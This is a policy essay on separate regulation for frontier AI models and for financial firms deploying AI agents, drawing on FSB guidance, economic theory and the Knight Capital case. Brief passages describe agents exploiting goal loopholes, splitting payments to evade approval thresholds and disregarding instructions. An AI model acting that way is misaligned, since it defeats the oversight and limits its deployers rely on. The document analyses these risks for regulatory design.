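# Separate rules and regulators for frontier AI models and for the firms that deploy AI agents in markets

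## Two kinds of risk and the rules written for each

Advanced AI creates two kinds of risk, one from the model itself and the other from the way a firm uses it. A model that writes good software may also be able to find and exploit flaws in other people's software, and it has that ability before any business uses it. When a bank lets software approve loans, or a trading house lets it place orders, a mistake can cost the firm, its customers and its creditors a great deal of money, even if the model is ordinary. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have to decide whether a single legal tool can govern both risks.

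A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The organisation that trains a model is its *developer* ("provider" in EU law). The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own business, whether or not it built the model, so a company that trains a model and then trades with it is both developer and deployer. An *AI agent* is a system that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders or making payments, mostly without a human approving each step.

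An *instrument* is a legal tool that a regulator can adjust, such as a testing duty or a capital requirement, and an *institution* is the public body that holds the tool. People often treat the question of how many instruments AI needs and the question of how many institutions it needs as one. But showing that frontier models and trading agents need different rules does not show that they need different regulators. In Britain, until 2013, a single authority policed both the soundness of financial firms and their treatment of customers, with different rules for each. In the United States, by contrast, three federal agencies apply essentially the same capital rules to different banks.

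### How a capability rule works

A capability rule applies to a developer because of what its model can do. It has a trigger, a duty and a remedy.

The usual trigger is a compute threshold: an amount of training computation above which the regulator presumes that a model needs special rules. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's line stands at 10^25 FLOP and California's at 10^26. A developer can estimate where it will fall before training begins, because for the standard kind of language model the total is roughly

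C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is a sum: processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly under the EU line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25 and is over.

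The case for the threshold is administrative and does not assume that the last five trillion tokens turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. The developer has the figures before the model exists, and a small company can easily tell that the rule does not apply to it.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, though, so a compute threshold can miss capable models and include less capable ones. Training methods improve, so a model below the threshold this year may match one that exceeded it two years ago. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's skill with a fraction of the computation. Other gains come after training, when the developer or a customer gives the model tools or lets it use more computation on each answer. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, may be dangerous in its own field at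 a modest size. Meanwhile, as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers models that are far from the frontier.

An evaluation is a more direct trigger. Testers give the model a task that stands in for the feared harm, such as breaking into a practice network without help, and the rule applies if the model succeeds. The result is closer to what the public cares about, but it comes later, since testers need a model to test. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompts or tools.

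The duties are much the same under either trigger. The developer must test for specified dangerous abilities, guard the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) against theft, and report its results and any serious incidents to the regulator. A full version of the rule also lets the regulator delay the model's release or restrict it to vetted users, though not every enacted law goes that far. This power is most useful before release, because once a developer has published the weights, other people hold copies that no order to the developer can recover.

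### How a prudential rule works

A prudential rule aims to keep a firm solvent and operating, or to keep its failure from harming others. A firm normally comes under such rules because of what it does. It needs authorisation to take deposits, sell insurance or deal in securities for clients, and the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not is the *regulatory perimeter*. How heavy the firm's duties are then depends on its size and its exposures (what it stands to lose, and to whom), not on how capable its software is.

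A bank's central duty is to hold capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that it need not repay on demand, chiefly its shareholders' money, and it takes losses before depositors do. Under the international Basel standards, a bank's capital must equal at least 8% of its assets, weighted for risk. A bank with €1,000 million of business loans at a weight of 100% therefore needs €80 million of capital and may fund the other €920 million with deposits and borrowing. If €50 million of the loans go bad, the bank's capital falls to €30 million and the depositors lose nothing. But the bank now needs €76 million of capital for its remaining €950 million of loans, so it has to raise capital or shrink. The minimum is set well above zero largely so that the supervisor can step in while the bank still has capital left.

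An exposure limit deals with concentration. The Basel standards generally cap a bank's exposure to any one borrower, or group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the portion best able to absorb losses. If the bank in the example has €60 million of Tier 1 capital, it can risk at most €15 million on one borrower, so that borrower's collapse alone cannot make the bank fail.

Neither rule mentions AI, but both already cover loans granted by an agent, which use up capital and count towards the same limit as a loan officer's. Capital rules deal less well with losses from malfunction. Basel has a separate capital charge for operational risk, meaning losses from failed processes, people and systems, but the charge is based on the bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses, so it does not immediately change when a bank hands its payments to an agent. Reports to the supervisor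 may also come too late, because an agent can build up a position and lose money on it well before the next one is due.

These losses depend more on controls inside the firm, such as order-size limits, a switch that cuts the agent off, and human sign-off. Large firms also write recovery plans for restoring their finances after a severe loss, and authorities plan how they would wind these firms down without interrupting payments or deposits. If a firm breaks the rules or runs short of capital, the supervisor can restrict its business, withdraw its authorisation or, as a last resort, have it wound down.

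These rules apply only to firms inside the regulatory perimeter. If a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent signs ruinous contracts, the manufacturer goes through ordinary insolvency, and no supervisor will have required it to hold a set amount of capital beforehand.

Prudential rules also divide into microprudential rules, which concern the soundness of individual firms, and macroprudential rules, which concern the stability of the whole system of firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* report on AI points out that firms' collective behaviour can endanger the system even where supervisors have managed the risks to each firm. Its example is a weakness in a widely used model that leads many lenders to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together. A supervisor who examined those lenders one at a time might find each of them careful and well capitalised.

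### What financial authorities expect of firms that use agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setters, has produced the most developed current statement on agents from the financial side. On 10 June 2026 it opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out 12 practices for financial institutions of every type. The practices cover governance by the board and senior management, the handling of each AI use from selection to monitoring, and the risks from cyberattacks and outside suppliers.

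The FSB singled out agents for several reasons. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and some errors appear only in live use. It may find a loophole that satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. People may be unable to reverse what it has done. Staff at a firm that runs many agents cannot realistically watch every decision as it happens.

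If nobody can follow every step an agent takes, human oversight depends on the firm choosing in advance which steps the agent may take alone. The consultation gives the first choice to the board and senior management, who set boundaries when they decide how much risk the firm will accept and might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical business areas. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported that the draft practices also include limits on what an agent can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds.

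A transaction threshold is easy to get wrong. Suppose a bank requires sign-off on any payment above €100,000. An agent could send fifty payments of €90,000, €4.5 million in all, without needing approval. It may do so without intending to evade the rule, if splitting the payments is the quickest way to reach its goal. A workable limit would have to apply to the running total as well as to each payment, and probably to the total across all the agents that draw on the same account.

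The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026 and strengthened the passages on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB attributed the change to responses to the draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. The FSB now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the degree of oversight should depend on how material and risky the use is, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

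The FSB also dropped a suggestion in its June draft that firms might adapt their personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it instead tells firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This looks like an improvement, because controls on staff rely on things like the fear of dismissal and a shared sense of what an instruction obviously excludes, and a firm can't assume that an agent has either.

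The FSB's practices are not binding. Under its charter, the FSB cannot create legal rights or obligations, and in June it called the practices a "menu" and said it did not intend to set an international standard. Firms must still obey applicable local law. Compared with the prudential rule described above, the FSB's text has a trigger (a higher-risk use) and something like a duty (approval at set points), but no remedy. A national supervisor would have to supply the remedy, perhaps by asking a bank to justify its limits during an ordinary inspection.

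It is uncertain whether national authorities will follow up. In the same week, a review led by Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, examined why countries had been slow to carry out earlier FSB recommendations. Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026) reports that the reviewers mostly blamed national differences in law and market structure, but also found that the FSB's own procedures had sometimes made the recommendations harder to carry out. They advised the FSB to begin with high-level principles on emerging risks and add detailed requirements as understanding grows. A loose text on agents is a reasonable first step under that approach, but for now it leaves firms to choose their own numbers.

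The practices are also addressed to financial institutions, and giving them stronger legal force would not change that. The FSB lists among the cyber risks to those institutions advanced models that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own, which shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. A bank can patch faster and rehearse its response, but it has no say in whether a developer releases such a model. It has only somewhat more influence over its own suppliers, which the FSB notes may change the model underneath a product without adequate notice. A large bank might negotiate for notice, but a small one will probably accept the terms offered.

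Developers have the opposite difficulty. An agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to a passage of the final report in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The deployer usually supplies both. Even a developer that tests its model thoroughly before release may never see the combination of model, payment system and instructions that a bank puts together six months later.

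### How far adoption has gone

The most quoted figures on agents in finance come from a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. Khaleej Times reported in June 2026 that 52% of the financial-sector respondents described their adoption of agents as active. This included 29% who were piloting agents and 23% who were scaling them up or transforming their business with them, so more than half of the "active" adopters were still running trials.

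The figures have other limits. They count respondents, so a small payments company may count as much as a global bank, and they do not measure the share of loans or trades that agents handle. Firms interested in AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Most importantly, the adoption figures do not show what an agent may do without permission. One large bank in the FSB consultation runs an agent that continuously watches for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to catch them. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in a year with its help. The bank's fraud team reviews and approves every rule before it takes effect. The bank would presumably count as an active adopter, even though its agent cannot block payments on its own.

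The FSB found little evidence so far of generative AI (the kind that produces text, code or images) trading with full autonomy, although firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. The share of firms whose agents commit money with nobody checking, which are the ones regulators worry about most, is therefore probably well below 52%, but the survey figures don't show how many there are.

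The two kinds of rule differ as follows.

| | Capability rule | Prudential rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a threshold, or a dangerous ability in an evaluation | An authorised activity, then the firm's size and exposures |
| Addressee | The developer | The financial firm, which may be a deployer |
| Evidence | Compute estimates, test results, incident reports | Accounts, positions, loss records, inspections of controls |
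| Timing | Mainly before release, with reporting afterwards | From authorisation onwards, for as long as the firm operates |
| Remedy | Delay or restrict the model's release | Restrict the firm's business or wind it down |

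## When one instrument is enough and when two are needed

Capability rules and prudential rules differ in nearly every respect, but a government might need only one of them if it made that rule strict enough or if the two risks tended to fall together. After the Second World War, economists asked a similar question about how many policy tools a government needs to steer an economy, and their answer is precise enough to try applying to AI.

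### Tinbergen's rule

Economists normally feed policies, such as a tax rate, into a model and work out the results, such as the level of employment. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (1952), the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen instead took the desired results as given and solved for the policies that would produce them. A government that wants two particular results but can set only one policy instrument has two equations in one unknown, and usually no setting satisfies both. Under Tinbergen's rule, a government therefore needs at least n independent instruments to hit n independent targets exactly.

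Here is an invented example. Let M be the risk that someone misuses a frontier model and D the risk of market losses from firms' AI agents, each on a scale where 100 is the level without any rules. Let c be the strictness of capability rules and e the strictness of exposure limits on the firms that deploy agents. Suppose that

M = 100 − 9c − e

D = 100 − c − 9e

Each step of c cuts misuse risk by nine points. It also cuts market-loss risk by one point, because a well-tested model presumably makes slightly fewer expensive mistakes. Each step of e cuts market-loss risk by nine points. It also cuts misuse risk by one point, perhaps because an agent that controls less money is less worth hijacking.

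If the government wants both risks at 60, it needs 9c + e = 40 and c + 9e = 40. The only solution is c = e = 4. Without exposure limits (e = 0), setting c at 4.44 brings misuse risk to 60 but leaves market-loss risk at 95.6. If the government uses only exposure limits, misuse risk is still 95.6 when market-loss risk reaches 60.

### When a single instrument will do

A government probably wants misuse risk to be at most 60, rather than exactly 60, and one instrument can meet two ceilings if it is strict enough. In the example, capability rules alone bring market-loss risk down to 60 when c reaches 40, ten times the strictness needed when both sets of rules are used. Misuse risk reaches zero when c is about 11, so any strictness beyond that only protects banks and traders from losses. In practice, this might mean withholding capable models from everyone, including hospitals and schools, to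 prevent trading firms from losing money with them.

To estimate how much the second instrument saves, suppose the cost of each rule rises with the square of its strictness. Two rules at 4 cost 16 + 16 = 32, and one rule at 40 costs 1,600. But this gap comes from the assumption that capability rules barely affect market losses. If each step of c cut market-loss risk by six points instead of one, capability rules alone could meet both ceilings at c = 6.67, for a cost of about 44, while the cheapest pair of rules would cost about 21. A second regime also has overheads (staff, forms, lawyers), and if those came to more than about 24, the government would do better with a single strict rule.

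Nobody has measured these coefficients for AI. Much of the disagreement about whether one law can cover both risks comes from different views of how large the cross-effects are, so people can reasonably reach different conclusions from the same theory.

One instrument can also be enough when both risks have the same cause. An agent that disregards its instructions could break into a computer network or send unauthorised payments, and a developer that trained this tendency out of its model would reduce both risks. Such training would do little about a lender whose agent follows its instructions but grants too many loans to one industry.

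### When two instruments count as one

Tinbergen's rule requires *independent* instruments, and a government may have fewer of these than it has laws. Suppose lawmakers also require outside auditors to check developers' tests, and each step of this duty cuts misuse risk by 18 points and market-loss risk by two, the same as two steps of c. The two laws then count as one instrument, because any mix of testing and audits cuts market-loss risk by one ninth as much as misuse risk. Hitting the misuse target therefore still leaves market-loss risk at 95.6.

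The economist James Tobin thought governments were in this position with their main economic tools. He argued in *On the theory of macroeconomic policy* (1990) that monetary policy (interest rates and credit) and fiscal policy (taxes and public spending) cannot secure both full employment and stable prices, because they affect those two goals in nearly the same proportions. The mix still matters for other things, such as how a country divides its output between investment and consumption. Likewise, audits might be worth having because they catch dishonest test reports, even if they bring a government no closer to safe markets.

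Tobin also argued that policymakers who are unsure of their tools' effects should diversify, as investors do, even if that means using more instruments than a strict count requires. Suppose a government wants to cut a risk by 40 points and has two tools, each of which cuts it by an average of 10 points a step, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Four steps of one tool give a standard deviation of 16 points, while two steps of each give about 11.3 if the tools' errors are unrelated. Given how little anyone knows about the effects of AI rules, this may be a better argument than Tinbergen's for having both kinds. But it depends on the errors being unrelated, and two rules that rely on the same flawed evaluation will fail together.

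### When the goals interact

In the example, a one-step change in either rule always has the same effect, but this is often not true of financial regulators' tools. Calice (2025), in *Navigating the Competition-Stability Nexus in Financial Services*, a World Bank working paper, extends Tinbergen's rule to a case where the two goals affect each other. More competition among banks makes the financial system more stable up to a point, and then less stable, because lenders with thin profits take bigger risks. In a World Bank summary of the paper, *Finding the sweet spot between bank rivalry and safety*, Calice points out that capital buffers and entry licences each affect both competition and stability. A regulator therefore has to work out where the market is relative to that point and adjust its tools as the market changes, rather than assign one tool to each goal and leave the settings alone.

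AI rules could interact in a similar way. Strict capability rules might reduce the number of approved models, and firms that all rely on the same few models could make the same mistakes together. To put this into the example, add c²/4 to market-loss risk:

D = 100 − c + c²/4 − 9e

Tightening capability rules now reduces market-loss risk only until c reaches 2, and increases it after that. Without exposure limits, the government cannot get market-loss risk below 99. Capability rules alone can no longer meet both ceilings, as they could in the original example. Exposure limits alone still can, but only at e = 40. Using both instruments meets the ceilings with much less regulation, at about c = 3.95 and e = 4.44.

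So interaction makes the instruments' settings depend on each other without reducing the number of instruments a government needs. This dependence is a problem for any plan that gives the two rules to separate bodies that don't communicate. Calice proposes that competition and prudential officials share data and sit on joint committees. His framework assumes that regulators can tell which side of the peak they are on. Researchers have decades of evidence about competition and stability in banking, but nothing comparable for AI.

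### From instruments to institutions

Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of instruments and does not specify who should control them. A single agency could set both c and e at 4. The case for two regulators therefore needs a further argument, and the economist Robert Mundell supplied part of one.

Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, considered a country with a fixed exchange rate and the goals of full employment without inflation and external balance, meaning that the money flowing into the country matches the money flowing out. The country has two tools, the interest rate and the government's budget. Both affect spending at home, but a higher interest rate also attracts foreign capital, so the interest rate has relatively more influence on the external balance.

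Mundell showed that a country can have enough tools and still make things worse by pairing them with the wrong goals. Suppose a country has full employment but more money is flowing out than in. The government raises taxes to reduce imports, which closes this external gap but threatens jobs. The central bank then cuts interest rates to protect jobs, capital leaves, and the gap ends up larger than it was at the start. Each further round widens it. If the central bank looks after the external balance and the government looks after jobs, each round leaves a smaller gap. Mundell concluded that policymakers should pair each policy with the objective it influences most. He noted that Tinbergen's rule concerns whether a solution exists, and that policymakers also need the pairing principle to reach it.

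The AI example behaves in the same way. One regulator adjusts capability rules until misuse risk is 60, and another adjusts exposure limits until market-loss risk is 60, without consulting each other. With no exposure limits in place, the first regulator sets c at 4.44. The second responds by setting e at 3.95, the first eases c to 4.01, and the second moves e to 4.00. After these two rounds, the settings almost exactly meet both targets.

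If the regulators swap goals and e starts at 4.1, which is slightly too strict, the regulator that uses capability rules to control market losses relaxes c to 3.1. The regulator that uses exposure limits to control misuse then has to raise e to 12.1 to compensate. That pushes market-loss risk so far below its target that the next correction would require c to be −68.9, which has no meaning.

Mundell's test is based on each instrument's relative influence. Suppose each step of tightening capability rules (c) cut misuse risk by nine points and market-loss risk by six, while each step of tightening exposure limits (e) cut them by one and two. Capability rules would be the stronger tool against both risks, but the stable arrangement would still use them for misuse and use exposure limits for market losses. So even if good model testing prevents more trading losses than bank supervision does,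 it does not follow that the tester should be responsible for trading losses.

The principle covers how to divide the work if a government divides it, but it does not show that two regulators are better than one. A single agency that held both instruments and knew both equations could set c = e = 4 in one step. Separate regulators each need to watch only their own target, which is a large advantage when nobody knows the equations. That advantage shrinks as the instruments overlap. If each step of a rule cut its own risk by nine points and the other risk by eight, the regulators would close only about a fifth of the remaining error in each round. A tenth of the error would remain after ten rounds, which could take a decade at the pace of ordinary rulemaking.

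### What happens to an agency with two missions

A different argument for separate regulators concerns effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. With two tasks, the simplest version of the pay formula is

wage = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

where β is a fixed amount, x₁ and x₂ are noisy measures of how well the worker did each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the bonus rates. In their main case, the worker's cost depends only on the total effort, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. The worker will then spend time on both tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If the employer cannot measure the second task at all, there is no bonus for it, and any bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their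 pupils' test scores. Critics of the plan expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found two solutions. The employer can pay a flat wage, or put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the other tasks into another job. They also found that each task should have exactly one person responsible for it, which suggests that two regulators will not cover a subject better by sharing it.

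Public agencies rarely pay bonuses, but legislators and the press reward them for results they can see. Banks regularly report their capital ratios, whereas nobody observes a cyberattack that did not happen because a developer delayed a model. An agency responsible for both might therefore focus on banks and neglect frontier models. After a dramatic attack, however, politicians may demand visible action against developers, and the agency's long-term work on lenders' internal controls is then likely to suffer.

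*The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) comes closer to the case of a regulator. In its model, officials work for their reputations, and their incentives are weaker when their agency pursues several missions, especially if outsiders are unsure which ones it is pursuing. Specialisation strengthens those incentives. This supports having specialised officials, but a government could have them inside one agency by giving the frontier team its own head, budget and annual report.

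Creating a separate agency removes the competing task but does not make frontier safety easier to measure. In *The Internal Organization of Government*, Tirole (1994) notes that some goals of public bodies are unmeasurable and that these bodies often lack comparable ones to be judged against. A country with one frontier regulator has nothing at home to compare it with, whether that regulator stands alone or sits inside a larger authority.

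Adding the task to an existing body still calls for caution. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) warns of lost accountability, conflict between institutions and poor coordination when competition authorities take on social goals or central banks take on environmental ones. Asking a central bank to judge how well a model can hack would stretch its mission in a comparable way. The warning also applies to an AI agency that began to set capital requirements. These are theoretical arguments about incentives, and the experience of regulators that governments have split or merged is a better guide to how strong the effects are.

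### Expertise and timing

The most obvious argument for division that comes from the nature of AI is that the two jobs need different people. A regulator testing whether a model can break into a network needs staff who can build the test, supply the right tools and recognise when a model failed because it was prompted poorly. A regulator supervising a bank's agents needs staff who can read accounts and judge whether the bank's limits would stop a bad run of trades.

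But the second job increasingly needs some of the first group's skills. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, doubt that regulators have the expertise to spot system-wide risks in the information they would collect from firms and their AI suppliers. They suggest that only the major AI providers' staff may have this expertise, and that the law might therefore require the providers to do the analysis. Splitting a small pool of specialists makes the shortage worse. If a government can hire 30 people who understand frontier models and a useful team needs 20, two regulators that divide them equally will both be understaffed. This counts strongly against two separate testing laboratories, but less against two regulators that share one.

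The timetable differs too. A decision about a model's release may take weeks and cannot wait, whereas a supervisor follows a bank for as long as it operates. In a combined agency, urgent releases could repeatedly take priority over routine inspections. This difference may be shrinking, however. Reed and colleagues want agents overseen while they run, with live access to logs and possibly a power to suspend the agents, because reviewers often cannot establish afterwards why an agent acted as it did. Evaluators of frontier models also have reason to keep testing after release, as people find new ways to use the models. If both regulators monitor live systems, they will want much of the same evidence.

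### Who knows what, and who can be held to it

Developers and deployers know different things. Reed and colleagues trace a chain from the developer, through companies that adapt a model for a particular purpose, to the business that deploys it and the people its actions affect. The developer knows the model's limitations and the ways it tends to fail, but not how customers will use it. A developer can document bias in its training data but probably cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The deployer knows the use best and may know nothing about weaknesses found further up the chain.

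Regulation normally assumes that the firm it holds responsible can both foresee a risk and control it. With AI agents, the firm that can foresee a risk may not be the one that can control it. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not learn of a risk: its suppliers may keep information confidential, the suppliers may not know they have created the risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' components work together. The researchers conclude that rules aimed only at the deployer are unlikely to work.

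The analysis supports separate duties for developers and deployers, but it gives reasons both for and against separate regulators. The last of the three reasons concerns risks that no single firm created, and these could go unaddressed if one regulator oversaw developers and another oversaw deployers. Reed and colleagues also want to bring the whole supply chain within the rules that govern its customers. They see some precedent in the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to secure certain terms from their outsourcing suppliers, and suppliers responded by offering special contracts for the sector. But they expect AI suppliers to resist similar promises about agents, because neither side can predict what an agent will do. Microsoft, a large AI supplier, funded the work, but the study recommends more regulation of suppliers, so the funding doesn't obviously bias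 it in Microsoft's favour.

They also describe an actual gap. When Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, investigated the social network X, it could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of users coming across illegal AI-generated images. It had no power to examine how the standalone service of the chatbot Grok created such images. A financial supervisor that can examine how a bank uses an agent, but not how the developer built it, could face a similar problem.

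### Separate layers of law

A more political argument for division is that a law with too many purposes stops serving its main one well. Michelle Lopes Maldonado makes this case in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She argues that frontier laws should cover only the few models that pose exceptional risks, such as mass casualties or damage worth billions of dollars, and that other laws should deal with harm that depends on how people use a system. She would keep these laws separate but let them refer to each other where appropriate.

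She worries that "frontier" will become a catch-all. She cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator that must apply exceptional duties to 200 models has less attention for the few that might be exceptionally dangerous, and the other developers pay for tests they do not need. Covering financial losses in the same law would make this worse, since almost any model can lose money if a firm gives it enough authority.

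Maldonado's second layer, however, covers discrimination, surveillance and the misuse of data, and she does not discuss the solvency of firms that deploy agents. Her argument about dilution applies fairly well to prudential rules, but her confidence that the layers can remain distinct may not. Discrimination by a lender is rarely much evidence of a model's hacking ability, but if a bank's agent breaks into another company's system to complete a task, the break-in is both a failure of the bank's controls and evidence of what the model can do.

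Overlapping layers of regulation add paperwork, and they can also discourage firms from looking for faults in their own systems. A bank that scores loan applicants in the EU is already subject to data-protection law, the EU's AI law, financial regulation, consumer-credit rules and equality law. Reed and colleagues point out that if the bank finds bias in its system because one regulator told it to look, the finding may be evidence of a breach under several of the other laws. A firm that monitors closely can't plead ignorance, so it may prefer to monitor as little as it can. Two AI regulators with separate reporting duties could give it more reason to do so. A single incident report that goes to both would reduce the work, but the firm would still have a reason not to look unless the law gave it some credit for finding and reporting its own faults.

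### Capability that firms add after training

The case for two regulators is probably weakest where it assumes that developers create capability and deployers only use it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine what they call *non-model gains*, meaning improvements in what AI can do that do not come from a better underlying model. Sources of these gains include tools, extra computation on each answer, *scaffolding* (the software that breaks a job into steps, feeds the model information and checks its work) and restricted assets, such as classified data about software flaws.

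These gains can be large enough to make it hard to say which models are at the frontier. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also report that Big Sleep, a Google system that connects a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Google built both the model and the tools, but outside teams have also assembled effective systems for finding flaws. Once someone publishes a good scaffold, others can copy it for free.

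In the worked example, suppose that customers' tools add 20 points to misuse risk after a model's release. To bring both risks back to 60, the government would have to tighten capability rules from 4 to 6.25, and every developer would bear the burden, including those whose customers had added nothing. A duty on the companies that build the powerful tools would be better targeted. Goemans and colleagues make a similar proposal, that a company whose system is much more capable than the underlying model should share responsibility for evaluating the system and reducing the risk. They concede that most systems add little and that the important ones would be hard to pick out from a very large number.

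Goemans and colleagues also discuss an objection that favours the existing focus on developers. The best-known demonstrations of powerful scaffolding used models at or near the frontier, so the model may still limit what tools can achieve. They reply that as ordinary models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of ability, even if the best system remains a frontier one. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer that would gain if responsibility moved towards its customers. But they want other measures to complement the rules on models, including some directed at the companies behind the models.

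Part of their argument supports a second instrument. When many agents interact in a market, one failure can set off others, and no test of a model on its own can predict this. Exposure limits and market-wide supervision at least address such losses directly. But tools and scaffolding give some control over dangerous abilities to companies that are neither frontier developers nor banks. A security firm that rents a model and builds its own attack software around it could add a great deal of capability, and a developer's regulator and a financial supervisor might both consider the firm someone else's responsibility.

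## Four incidents that separate model risk from deployer risk

Four cases from 2012 to 2026 suggest that model risk and deployer risk can arise separately, though one of the cases would have concerned both kinds of regulator. If the two risks always arose together, a single strict rule might be enough.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order-routing software built up unwanted positions for about 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

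The software, which was not AI, split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more child orders once they had filled the parent. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

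In July 2012 Knight added code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. On 1 August seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled.

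The router turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

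Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this, because an internal system sent them 97 emails identifying the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

A capability rule would not have covered the router, because it was never trained, so it used no training compute, and an evaluator would have found no dangerous ability in it. But a rule aimed at this kind of failure was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it had applied to brokers since July 2011.

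The rule covers brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. A broker must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule's stated purposes include protecting the broker's finances, other market participants and the stability of the financial system. That makes it a prudential rule, although it does not tell a broker how much capital to hold.

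Knight had several pieces of such a system but had not connected them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Knight's main risk screen showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also lacked an adequate check that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it.

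A rough calculation suggests that a working limit would have prevented most of Knight's loss. The two sets of positions add up to $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At that pace, a hard stop at $2 million would have halted trading within a second, and a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have halted it in about 40 seconds. If losses rose in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million under the firm-wide limit. The positions surely grew less evenly than this, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. A capital requirement, by comparison, could only have helped Knight survive the loss.

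The Knight case shows what the rule requires more clearly than how well anyone enforced it. Knight's own compliance review had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without considering whether others could fail in a similar way. In March 2012, because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

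The regulator also acted late. In a press release, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost, and described the case as the first enforcement action under the rule. To do better with AI agents, a supervisor would probably have to test a firm's limits, for instance by having the firm run a deliberately faulty agent in a copy of its systems, because Knight had been satisfied with a paper review.

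### Project Vend, 2025

A firm can also lose money with an advanced model for reasons unrelated to the model's dangerous abilities. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had an agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment.

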